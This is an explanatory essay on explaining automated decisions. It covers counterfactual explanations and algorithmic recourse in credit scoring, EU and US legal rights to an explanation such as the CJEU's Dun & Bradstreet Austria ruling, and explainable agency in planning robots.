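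These notices cannot replace the effects test. The bank's formula gives points for years at an address, which could work against a group whose members move often. As with COMPAS, an explanation of one decision would not reveal this pattern. In May 2026 the CFPB also dropped reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so auditors have less data to examine. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers have sued the agency over the April changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

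National banks also answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In November 2026 it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The framework doesn't change banks' legal obligations or create enforceable standards, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC acknowledges in the framework that complex and opaque systems may make an outcome harder to explain. The advocacy group Better Markets objected that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

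Colorado is going further than the federal agencies. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct errors. The applicant in the example would see her income, her missed payment and her two years at the address, and could object if she had in fact paid on time.

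### Counterfactual explanations

A list of principal reasons does not show the applicant how much would have to change. If she sees "income" on her notice and raises her income to 40,000, the level of a typical approved applicant, her score rises only to 7 and the bank refuses her again.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people about a small change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision. To find one, the software searches for an altered application, x′, by solving this problem:

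minimize over x′, maximize over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the real application, f(x′) is the score of the altered one, and y′ is the score it needs, which is 8 here. The squared term penalises missing that score. The last term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two applications, so the search favours small changes. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and the software raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

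The distance has to combine money, payments and years, which have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's usual spread in the training data and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |change in the feature| ÷ MAD of the feature

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it for income, the software finds the median income, measures how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Adding up the changes in this way favours explanations that are easier to read because they alter few features.

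The applicant is 3 points short, and she could make up the difference by changing any one of the three features. Suppose the MADs are 10,000 for income, one for missed payments and four years for residence:

| What would have been different | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 45,000 instead of 30,000 | 9 − 3 + 2 = 8 | 15,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.5 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 6 − 0 + 2 = 8 | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 |
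| Five years at the address instead of two | 6 − 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 |

All three statements are true. The search would return the smallest change, and the bank would write that it would have approved the loan if she had lived at her address for five years.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes why this method has become standard. It takes little computation and works on any model, and the bank does not have to open the black box. It is also easier for applicants to understand than a table of statistics, since children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how past events could have gone differently. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and obtain better ones in future, although contesting a decision raises its own legal questions.

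### From counterfactuals to recourse

If the decision is correct, an applicant who wants a better one needs recourse, meaning steps she can take to get it. A counterfactual may not offer any. For example, "We would have approved you if you had not missed a payment" is accurate, but she cannot go back and make the payment on time.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu addressed this in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019). They limited the search to features that a person can alter and looked for the cheapest change among them:

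minimize cost(a), where f(x + a) ≥ 8 and a is an action open to this person

Here a is the set of changes she makes to her application x. The cost represents how hard those changes are for her, which may have little to do with how common they are in the training data. Suppose she rates each extra year at her address as 1 unit of effort and each extra 5,000 of income as 2. Either change adds 1 point to her score, and she needs 3. Staying for three more years takes 3 units and raising her income to 45,000 takes 6, so her easiest recourse is to stay. Someone about to be promoted might rate an extra 5,000 as half a unit, and would do better to wait for the raise.

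Neither recommendation includes the missed payment, the principal reason on her notice. The bank has obeyed the law by disclosing it, but she can only wait for the bank to stop counting it, if it ever does. If the record is wrong, however, the missed payment is the most useful item on the notice, because correcting it would raise her score to 8 and reverse the refusal at once, whereas advice to stay for three more years would leave the mistake in place.

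Ustun and colleagues also proposed running this calculation for a whole population before a lender adopts a model. Such an audit could identify people for whom the changes needed for approval are possible in theory but unrealistic. For example, someone with five missed payments and two years at an address would need an income of 105,000 to pass the bank's test. The audit would also give a regulator information that individual notices do not, such as whether the necessary changes are harder for some groups than for others.

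Huang and Grote summarize two reasons philosophers have given for why recourse matters. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people can plan their lives only if institutions behave in regular and understandable ways, and that recourse lets people work towards a goal without relying on luck. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien think of recourse as giving people real options, so they see little value in a single recommendation that someone cannot afford to follow. They think good recourse offers several routes that differ in cost and time.

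### Changes that cause other changes

The calculation so far assumes that the applicant can change one feature without changing the others. Karimi and colleagues (2021) objected that actions have causal effects, so changing one feature may change others.

Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 45,000, but it is in another city. She has to move, so her years at the current address fall to zero. Her new score is 9 − 3 + 0 = 6, and the bank refuses her again even though she raised her income to the level given in the counterfactual. After the move, she would need an income of 55,000 to be approved.

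Causal effects can also make recourse easier. If she stays in her present job and her salary rises by 2,500 a year, then after two years she earns 35,000 and has lived at her address for four years. Her score is then 7 − 3 + 4 = 8, so she needs to wait only two years instead of the three required if her income stayed fixed.

To give correct advice, a bank needs a causal model of how the features affect one another, as well as its scoring model. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines counterfactual explanations within such a causal model. In one example, a good explanation for an unfavourable decision is that one variable was 75,000 rather than 85,000. The explanation also specifies which other variable keeps its value and which one is involved in the change, so that the recipient does not misunderstand the less demanding recommendation. This precision is hard to achieve because a bank's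 records show only that income and length of residence are correlated, not whether this applicant would move if she changed jobs. Her knowledge of the local job market may be a better guide than any model the bank could build.

### What the explanations take for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that both kinds of explanation depend on easily overlooked assumptions. The most basic is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Raise your income by 15,000" describes a change to an entry on a form, which an applicant might achieve by working longer hours, retraining, changing jobs or adding a partner to the application. These options differ greatly in difficulty and in how they affect the other entries.

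Distance measures also assume that the training data show how changes in different features compare. With the MADs above, five years at the address is the nearest counterfactual. In a city full of renters who move often, the MAD for residence might be one year. The same change would then have a distance of 3, and "no missed payment" would be the nearest counterfactual. The bank's explanation would differ between the two cities even though the applicant's own circumstances, and so what is easier for her, are the same.

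The features used in a credit decision also affect other parts of an applicant's life. Staying at an address for three more years could mean turning down a better job or living with a violent partner. A program that measures only the effect on the credit score would still recommend staying.

There are usually many possible counterfactuals, so someone has to choose among them. Even if the applicant's income can change only in steps of 5,000, there are two more ways to reach exactly 8 points: an income of 35,000 with four years at the address, or 40,000 with three. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual and proves that some types always exist but can be numerous, especially when features can take many values. Other types are concise but do not exist for every decision. Finding either kind is generally intractable, so software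 for a complex model may have to return whichever one its search happens to find.

Barocas and colleagues warn that being able to choose which explanation to give hands decision makers unchecked power. A bank could cite the five years at the address if it does not want the applicant back, or her income if it hopes to keep her as a customer. Both explanations would be faithful to the model, so an auditor who tested only for faithfulness would find nothing wrong. Barocas and colleagues also see a paradox in using such explanations to respect people's autonomy, because to pick a useful one, the bank has to decide for the applicant what suits her or collect more information about her life.

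Giving her several counterfactuals would leave more of the choice to her. Huang and Grote propose also letting people test a limited number of their own. The applicant might ask what would happen if she earned 40,000 and stayed for one more year, and learn that this would be enough. She can take her family, her lease and her prospects at work into account without telling the bank about them. Huang and Grote meant this to help people contest decisions, but it is just as useful for planning.

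However, the more useful such answers are, the more they reveal about the model, a tension that Barocas and colleagues identify. Anyone who knows that the bank's score is a weighted sum can work out the entire decision rule from the application and the three counterfactuals in the table. An extra 15,000 of income, one fewer missed payment and three more years each close the same gap, so the weights on 10,000 of income, one missed payment and one year must be in the ratio 2 to 3 to 1. The application then gives the passing mark. Copying a neural network would take many more questions, and limiting the number of questions would slow this down. Publishing a formula as simple as this one would help applicants more than any selection of counterfactuals, despite the risks of copying and manipulation.

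The advice to earn 45,000 also assumes that earning 50,000 would be enough, but a complex model may not be monotonic, so a higher income could at some point lower the score. The advice also treats the decision as a yes or no, when lending decisions often involve more than that. A bank might approve a score of 8 at a high interest rate and reserve its best rate for a score of 12, in which case the nearest counterfactual would lead the applicant to an expensive loan.

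### When the bank changes its model

Recourse takes time, and banks replace their models. Suppose the applicant follows the bank's advice and stays at her address for three more years. Meanwhile, the bank trains a new model on recent loans, and this model gives 0.8 points instead of 1 for each year at an address. Her score is now 6 − 3 + 4 = 7, so the bank refuses her again.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed a way to prepare for this in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). Their method looks for changes that would still succeed if the model's weights shifted within a chosen range. For the applicant, suppose the weight for residence could fall as low as 0.8 and the weight for income as low as 1.8. In the worst case, with her present income, she needs:

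1.8 × 3 − 3 + 0.8 × years ≥ 8, so years ≥ 7

Robust advice would therefore be to stay five more years instead of three. This protects her better if the model changes, but two of those years may prove unnecessary. A wider range would make the advice safer but require her to stay even longer, and no range covers a new model that uses different features altogether.

A bank could take on this risk by promising to approve her if she meets certain conditions by a certain date. She would then know what to aim for, but the bank might have to honour a rule it had since found to be a poor guide to repayment. A one-year promise would be more realistic than a five-year one, and would favour recommendations that people can carry out quickly.

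The applicants' own behaviour can also make a model out of date. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe recourse as a change in both the decision and the facts it concerns. In lending, this means that the bank approves the loan and the borrower repays it. A higher score under the bank's formula does not guarantee repayment. Length of residence, for example, may predict repayment only because people with secure jobs tend to move less. If many refused applicants stay where they are to gain points, their scores will rise without any improvement in their ability to repay. The bank will then see more defaults among long-term residents and give residence less weight in its next model, so the applicants who followed the advice will gain less from it.

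König and colleagues (2025) found that recommendations can lose their validity when they involve changing features that do not cause the outcome, and they advise recommending changes only to features that do. For this applicant, that would mean earning more, which should help her repay the loan, even though staying at her address for three years is the easier way to reach 8 points.

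## Dun and Bradstreet Austria: the legal right to an explanation

American borrowers receive reasons for a refusal under a law on credit discrimination, while in the European Union the main right to an explanation comes from data protection law. The leading EU case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The operator had obtained the assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specializes in credit assessments.

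The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to provide this information. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, the company appealed, relying on an Austrian rule that exempted trade secrets. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR because it had neither given the customer the information nor adequately explained why it could not. That decision was final, but the Viennese court that had to enforce it did not know what the company had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

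### What the company has to explain

The CJEU ruled on case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data it used, and how. Merely handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand it. Data Protection Report adds that the court took the same view of a detailed description of every step.

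If the bank from the loan example had to follow this ruling, it would have to tell the refused applicant that it had used her income, her missed payment and her years at her address, and how each had affected her score. Sending her the scoring formula would not be enough, although this formula is so short that it would give her nearly the same information. If it had thousands of weights, she would learn nothing from it, and a usable summary would have to leave most of it out.

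The court suggested that one appropriate way to write such a summary might be to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the court did not call it that or require it.

The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. They also create a problem for companies that use neural networks. Data Protection Report notes that the judgment leaves unclear what a company must provide when even its developers do not fully understand how the model reaches a decision. Counterfactuals for such a model can take a lot of computation to produce and may be only approximate.

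The court ruled that a company does not have to reveal trade secrets directly to the customer, but cannot withhold information merely by calling it secret. It must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Austrian exemption was therefore unlawful, because it decided in advance what has to be decided case by case. In Wisconsin, by contrast, Northpointe kept the COMPAS formula from both Eric Loomis and the judges by claiming it was secret. Under a rule like the European one, a court would at least have examined the formula before deciding whether Loomis could see it.

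Such an examination requires technical expertise, and Data Protection Report questions whether courts and authorities have enough of it to understand what a company gives them. It also notes that it is unclear how a company could appeal against an order to disclose. Further cases may help, such as the privacy group noyb's complaint to the Swedish authority about a request to Swedbank for information on how it calculates mortgage rates.

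### From a French law to the GDPR

The idea behind the judgment goes back to a French law of January 1978 on data processing and civil liberties. The law gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning used in automated processing when an organization relied on the results against them. It also barred public bodies and companies from relying solely on an automated profile for decisions that involved judging someone's behaviour. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 took up both ideas, giving people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions and a right to know the logic behind them.

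The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. Its Article 22 generally prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies may still make such decisions in some cases, such as when a contract requires it, but must then let people give their point of view, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Austrian customer used the right to meaningful information in Article 15.

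Even before these provisions applied, scholars disagreed about whether they created a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create one. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it would not, because the phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" occurs only in recital 71, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the law but are not binding. They thought the binding articles required only general information about how a system works, which a company could write before making any decisions. Other scholars answered that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people understand and contest what happened to them. Wachter and Mittelstadt still thought people should have explanations, and soon afterwards proposed counterfactuals with Chris Russell.

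National courts often took the narrower view. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only the weights it gave to factors across all cases, not the reasons for an individual result, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. In other cases, judges held that an explanation did not need to let a person recalculate their own score. The 2025 judgment is compatible with that last point, but a company that must explain how it used a particular customer's data can no longer disclose only general weights.

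The customer also needed an earlier ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Before that, an agency could say that only the lender had made a decision, and the lender could say that it did not know how the score was calculated. Without the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have argued that the phone operator had made the only decision.

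### Newer rights in the AI Act and consumer credit

Even after SCHUFA, the GDPR right depends on how heavily the decision relies on the automated result. A company might escape it by having an employee weigh the score seriously alongside other information. Two newer laws also cover decisions in which people play a larger part:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
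|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The organization responsible for the automated decision | The "deployer", meaning the organization that uses the AI system | The lender |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Ones based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with similar effects, that the person thinks harm their health, safety or fundamental rights | Assessments of creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data |
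| What to explain | The logic involved, its significance and its expected consequences | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| Starting date | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026, but see below | 20 November 2026, through national laws |

Górski considers the Consumer Credit Directive clearer than the GDPR on this point because it applies whenever automated processing is "involved". The directive also takes priority over Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers only cases where no other EU law provides the same right. A refused borrower will therefore mostly rely on the directive, while a rejected job applicant may need Article 86. The Austrian customer would still need the GDPR, having wanted a phone service rather than a loan.

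It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the AI Act through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on a literal reading the right already exists. However, the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most duties for them do not apply to the systems concerned until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no "high-risk" system to explain. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives December 2027 as the date for the high-risk obligations on the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, and August 2028 for those on AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

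In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC describes the new right as essential for redress. *The Right to Explanation*, a 2025 law journal article, argues that there are structural weaknesses in how people can enforce it and hold companies to account. One gap is that the wording sets no deadline for the explanation. Article 86 is also written as if the organization that uses the AI system makes the decision. In the Austrian case, one company ran the system and another turned the customer away, so the problem that the SCHUFA judgment solved for the GDPR could return.

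Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations may make fully automated decisions in more circumstances, provided they inform people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. California's privacy regulator has given consumers a right to ask about the logic of an automated system and the outcome in their own case when the system replaces human judgement in important decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. Businesses that already use such systems must comply by 1 January 2027. They may withhold trade secrets without first submitting them to a court, which the CJEU requires.

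### The moral argument for the right

In 2022, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh published an influential moral argument for a right to an explanation. As Huang and Grote describe it, she bases the right on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to stand up for themselves with an adequate understanding of how an institution treats them. They need this to plan for future decisions and to challenge past ones.

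One of her examples is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who applied for low-skilled service jobs. Employers rejected him after using an algorithm that took account of personality tests. The resulting lawsuit was based on the claim that the tests were irrelevant to the work and excluded people with certain mental health conditions. Behm could not have made this claim if he had thought the employers had simply found someone with more experience.

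Some critics object that the right holds algorithms to a higher standard than other decision makers. Public agencies and companies seldom explain their ordinary decisions in such depth, and making them do so would be costly. Others doubt that explanations would help, because most people lack the knowledge of statistics and of the subject needed to interpret them. Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo made this second argument in 2025 and proposed that independent institutions should establish the safety of models, much as regulators do for medicines.

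Huang and Grote (2026) reply that such alternatives leave the individual with nothing to do. Keeping both individual explanations and independent review also helps catch more errors. An independent body can discover that a model is wrong more often about one group than another, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, but it is unlikely to notice that one customer's file contains someone else's debts, which the customer would recognize immediately.

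### Three meanings of a correct decision

The CJEU treated the right to information mainly as a way for people to use their right to contest a decision. To judge whether an explanation serves that purpose, it is necessary to know what would make a decision wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions that a lender might make about the same person:

normatively correct decision: approve if this person would repay

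epistemically correct decision: approve if P(repay | true features) > threshold

actual decision: approve if the model's estimate from the recorded features > threshold

"Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim, not to morality. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it can't be certain who will, so it accepts some risk by setting a threshold, such as an 80 percent probability of repayment. The epistemically correct decision is the best one the bank could make with the features it considers if it knew the true probabilities. In practice it has only a model's estimates, calculated from records that may contain mistakes.

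Suppose 90 percent of people with an applicant's true features repay their loans. Her file wrongly includes a missed payment, so the model estimates a 70 percent chance that she will repay, and the bank refuses her a loan. The refusal is epistemically incorrect. Nobody can yet know whether it is also normatively incorrect, because she might be one of the 10 percent who default.

A person who contests a decision, unlike someone seeking recourse, argues that the bank's prediction does not fit the current facts. Freiesleben and colleagues hold the bank to its own standards because most disputes never reach a court. A bank that wants to lend to people with a probability of repaying above 80 percent has a reason to reverse a refusal once it sees evidence that the applicant exceeds that threshold.

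### Explanations that reveal an error somewhere nearby

Explanations can expose strange behaviour. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on data about 1,000 German borrowers and searched for counterfactuals for the applicants it rejected. The model rejected one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances.

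This conflicts with the common intuitions that nearly identical applicants will receive the same decision and that requesting a larger loan will not make approval more likely. If both intuitions are right here, one of the model's decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval of the larger loan rather than the refusal of the smaller one.

A small example adapted from the paper shows how this can happen. Each applicant has a single feature, x, between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying. The bank's threshold is 0.5. Its model is badly wrong. It estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

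| Value of x | True probability | Model's estimate | Actual decision | Epistemically correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that the bank would have approved them at 0.26. They may rightly complain that such a tiny difference should not matter, but the remedy would be to refuse the person at 0.26 as well.

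LIME provides even weaker evidence. Around 0.60, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability goes up. LIME would show this accurately, and anyone who knew the subject would see that the estimates were wrong. Yet the bank makes the correct decision about everyone between 0.50 and 0.70, because the wrong estimates all stay on the right side of the threshold.

The researchers reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME that finds a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the same decision for similar people. In the German data, a simpler tree refused everyone with certain kinds of checking account who wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Someone might object that applicants with good savings deserve approval even for long loans. If so, the model is wrong about some people who fit the rule and have good savings, but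 perhaps not about the person who objected.

All of this assumes that the intuitions are correct, and sometimes they aren't. A bank may lawfully lend to an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old. Someone with an exceptionally high income may be irregularly self-employed and so less likely to repay.

These results limit the value of the CJEU's suggestion. Telling customers how a change in their data would have altered the result may show them how to succeed next time, and an absurd answer may justify investigating the decision. But such an explanation will rarely prove that the company should have accepted them.

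### Evidence that should reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the same person. Some choices in training are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. If a bank changed these choices, it could get a model that is just as accurate overall but treats some applicants differently.

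Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve her. If approval is epistemically correct, 60 models are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are wrong. In general:

probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

The bank's procedure had at least a 40 percent chance of producing a model that was wrong about her. The bank can hardly defend its refusal by citing its model, since it had no better reason to choose that model than one of the 40 others. But the smaller share can never exceed half, so this evidence can show that a decision was close to arbitrary but not that approval would have been right. It therefore supports review by a person more strongly than automatic reversal. Agreement among the models would not prove the bank right either, because they could all share the same fault.

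Incorrect data are a more direct reason to reverse a decision. A credit history may list the same debt twice, or a court record may belong to someone else with the same name. If an applicant can prove the correct values, and the bank's own model approves her with those values, the bank can uphold its refusal only by doubting its model. To find such errors, people need to see the data about them and test a limited number of alternative values.

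The remaining kind of evidence concerns facts outside the model's inputs. If a program flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might have handwritten notes and a version history that show how the essay developed. A professor would look at these, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that organizations using algorithms should consider such evidence too. They appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on everything they know. They also prove that, on average, ideal predictions from more features lead to no more wrong decisions than ideal predictions from fewer.

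In practice, a bank's model cannot process a letter from a future employer, so the applicant has to persuade a loan officer that it changes her probability of repaying. She will leave out whatever counts against her, and the officer may give too much weight to what she includes. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the process often becomes a negotiation. They think companies should be most willing to consider such evidence when their model is inaccurate or uncertain about the person.

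Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all of this. The right to give one's point of view would cover new evidence, and a broad reading of the right to an explanation would cover testing alternative values and learning how far models disagree. Recital 71 calls on organizations to correct inaccurate data and reduce the risk of errors. The CJEU has not gone that far. Under its suggestion about varying the data, the company chooses which variation to describe, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues would let the customer choose. They acknowledge that training several models is expensive and that answering customers' queries could reveal business secrets. But they doubt that a company should automate decisions if it cannot afford to let people contest them.

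### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They say information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it does not prove that the company should reverse the decision. They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

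In a discrimination case, a single counterfactual such as "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" is evidence of wrongdoing, whether or not the applicant would have done the job well. It does not have to describe the smallest change that would have led to an interview. If an extra year of experience would also have been enough, the employer cannot defend itself by mentioning only that. One explanation is unlikely to serve both contestation and recourse, because recourse requires features that people can change, which most discrimination does not concern.

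Finding the right counterfactual is harder. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. Three characteristics with one alternative value each give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

Some counterfactuals also require expert knowledge. Huang and Grote imagine a model that rates Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The prediction makes sense for most vegans, who tend to get less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reason does not apply to him. Even if the model is right about 95 percent of people, he has grounds to think he is in the other 5 percent. He can argue this only if he knows how diet, iron and his condition are connected.

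Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find plain mistakes in the data. A bank might refuse Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She would notice the error if the explanation included that ratio, but it might cover her savings instead. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank ask her to check her record instead, and Freiesleben and colleagues want this too.

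For the harder cases, Huang and Grote think a case worker should help people test their own counterfactuals, an idea they take from Vredenburgh. They compare the case worker to a doctor treating a patient with headaches. The patient knows their own life best but may not realize which detail matters until the doctor asks. A case worker who knew Behm's medical history could have suggested asking how his personality test had affected the result. This would cost far more than generating a counterfactual automatically, and they leave open how much cost society should accept.

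### Matching explanation methods to the law

Companies that want to comply with Article 86 also have to choose among existing methods. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten of them from 1 to 5 on several properties. For Article 86, they looked for explanations that are faithful, robust (similar cases receive similar explanations, and outsiders cannot easily manipulate them) and short. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the three:

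score for SHAP = (1.0 for faithfulness + 0.8 for robustness + 0.6 for brevity) ÷ 3 = 0.8

This was the highest score. Anchors came next with 0.68, because its rules are very short but can change from one run to the next. The same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE, a method that generates several counterfactuals, and only 0.4 for LIME.

These numbers are less objective than they look, because ChatGPT drafted the initial ratings and the researchers then revised all of them after consulting published evaluations. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. Their ranking also omits part of what Article 86 requires, because a method that examines only a model's inputs and outputs cannot describe the system's role in the procedure. For example, SHAP can show that income lowered an applicant's credit score, but not whether a loan officer questioned that score.

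Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, compared explanation methods with several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They concluded that each area requires explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them. They found that the methods fall short most on correctness and on estimating how reliable an explanation is.

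Górski thinks better methods would not close the gap, because the law requires a different kind of answer. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the firing of neurons or the wandering thoughts behind the ruling. A judge who relies on an expert witness also has to do more than report that the expert decided the matter, and Górski would hold a bank that relies on a credit agency to the same standard.

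Górski supports this with studies in which lawyers saw passages that LIME, SHAP or a similar method had highlighted as important to a model's classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the highlighting, which did not resemble the facts, evidence and arguments they normally work with. He prefers the approach of European data protection guidelines to weights and formulas. Under these guidelines, an organization should describe the categories of data it uses and why they are relevant, how it builds a person's profile, and how it uses the profile to make decisions.

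If a company can justify a decision without explaining how its model works, it could give respectable reasons that played no part in the model's output. A higher court can reject a judge's reasons on appeal, whatever the judge was privately thinking, but a refused customer usually has no such court to turn to. The CJEU also requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". A bank could both justify its decision and explain the procedure by telling the applicant that it counted one missed payment against her, why it considers missed payments relevant, which of its rules or legal duties it was following, and how she can correct the record. She could then dispute the fact, its relevance or the rule, provided someone has checked that the missed payment did lower her score.

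## Robots and planning agents that account for their own decisions

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a military robot whose commander asks, after a mission, why it abandoned a high-priority goal to pursue another one. The example illustrates explainable agency, an agent's own ability to report and justify its decisions when asked. Unlike a credit model, which turns one application into one score, the robot makes a long series of connected choices, and the commander's question may concern a goal, an obstacle or an alternative that the robot rejected hours earlier.

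Many such robots choose their actions by planning. The software has a goal, a description of the situation and a list of possible actions with their conditions and effects. It searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes explanations of these goal-driven agents from data-driven explanations, which relate a model's output to its input. LIME and SHAP produce data-driven explanations.

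### Debriefing a simulated fighter pilot

After a mission, fighter pilots describe what happened and defend their main decisions. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) presented Debrief, a program that let a simulated pilot do the same. In one example, the simulated pilot is on patrol when an unknown aircraft appears on its radar. A surveillance plane confirms that the aircraft is hostile, and the pilot destroys it with a missile. Afterwards, the user selects "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission and asks why.

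MYCIN had kept a record of the rules behind its conclusions, but Debrief stored only the situation at each decision, such as which aircraft was present and whether it was known to be hostile, and worked out the reasons later. It put the pilot program back into the stored situation, disconnected from the flight simulator, and checked that the program made the same decision. Then it removed one fact at a time and ran the decision again. If the program now chose a different action, the missing fact had been one of the reasons. Explaining the decision to use weapons took seven reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find out which facts about it did. The reruns also showed that the pilot might have flown towards the aircraft in slightly different circumstances.

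Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief and found its explanations very helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. They often wanted to question statements within an explanation, so Johnson added a way to ask why the agent believed something. For example, a user could ask why it believed its rules of engagement allowed it to fire. The answer would be that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that electronic equipment had identified it and that the surveillance plane had confirmed this.

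### An army game and the name "explainable AI"

Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described a similar feature in Full Spectrum Command, a game that trains US Army captains to command about 120 soldiers in urban combat. After a mission, the captain can replay it, click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about the platoon's task, progress, casualties and ammunition. The software answers by filling in prepared sentences with data from a log of the mission.

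The log showed what a platoon was doing but not always why. The system could not explain to a captain why a platoon secured a building's perimeter before the assault, because nobody had entered the reason, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

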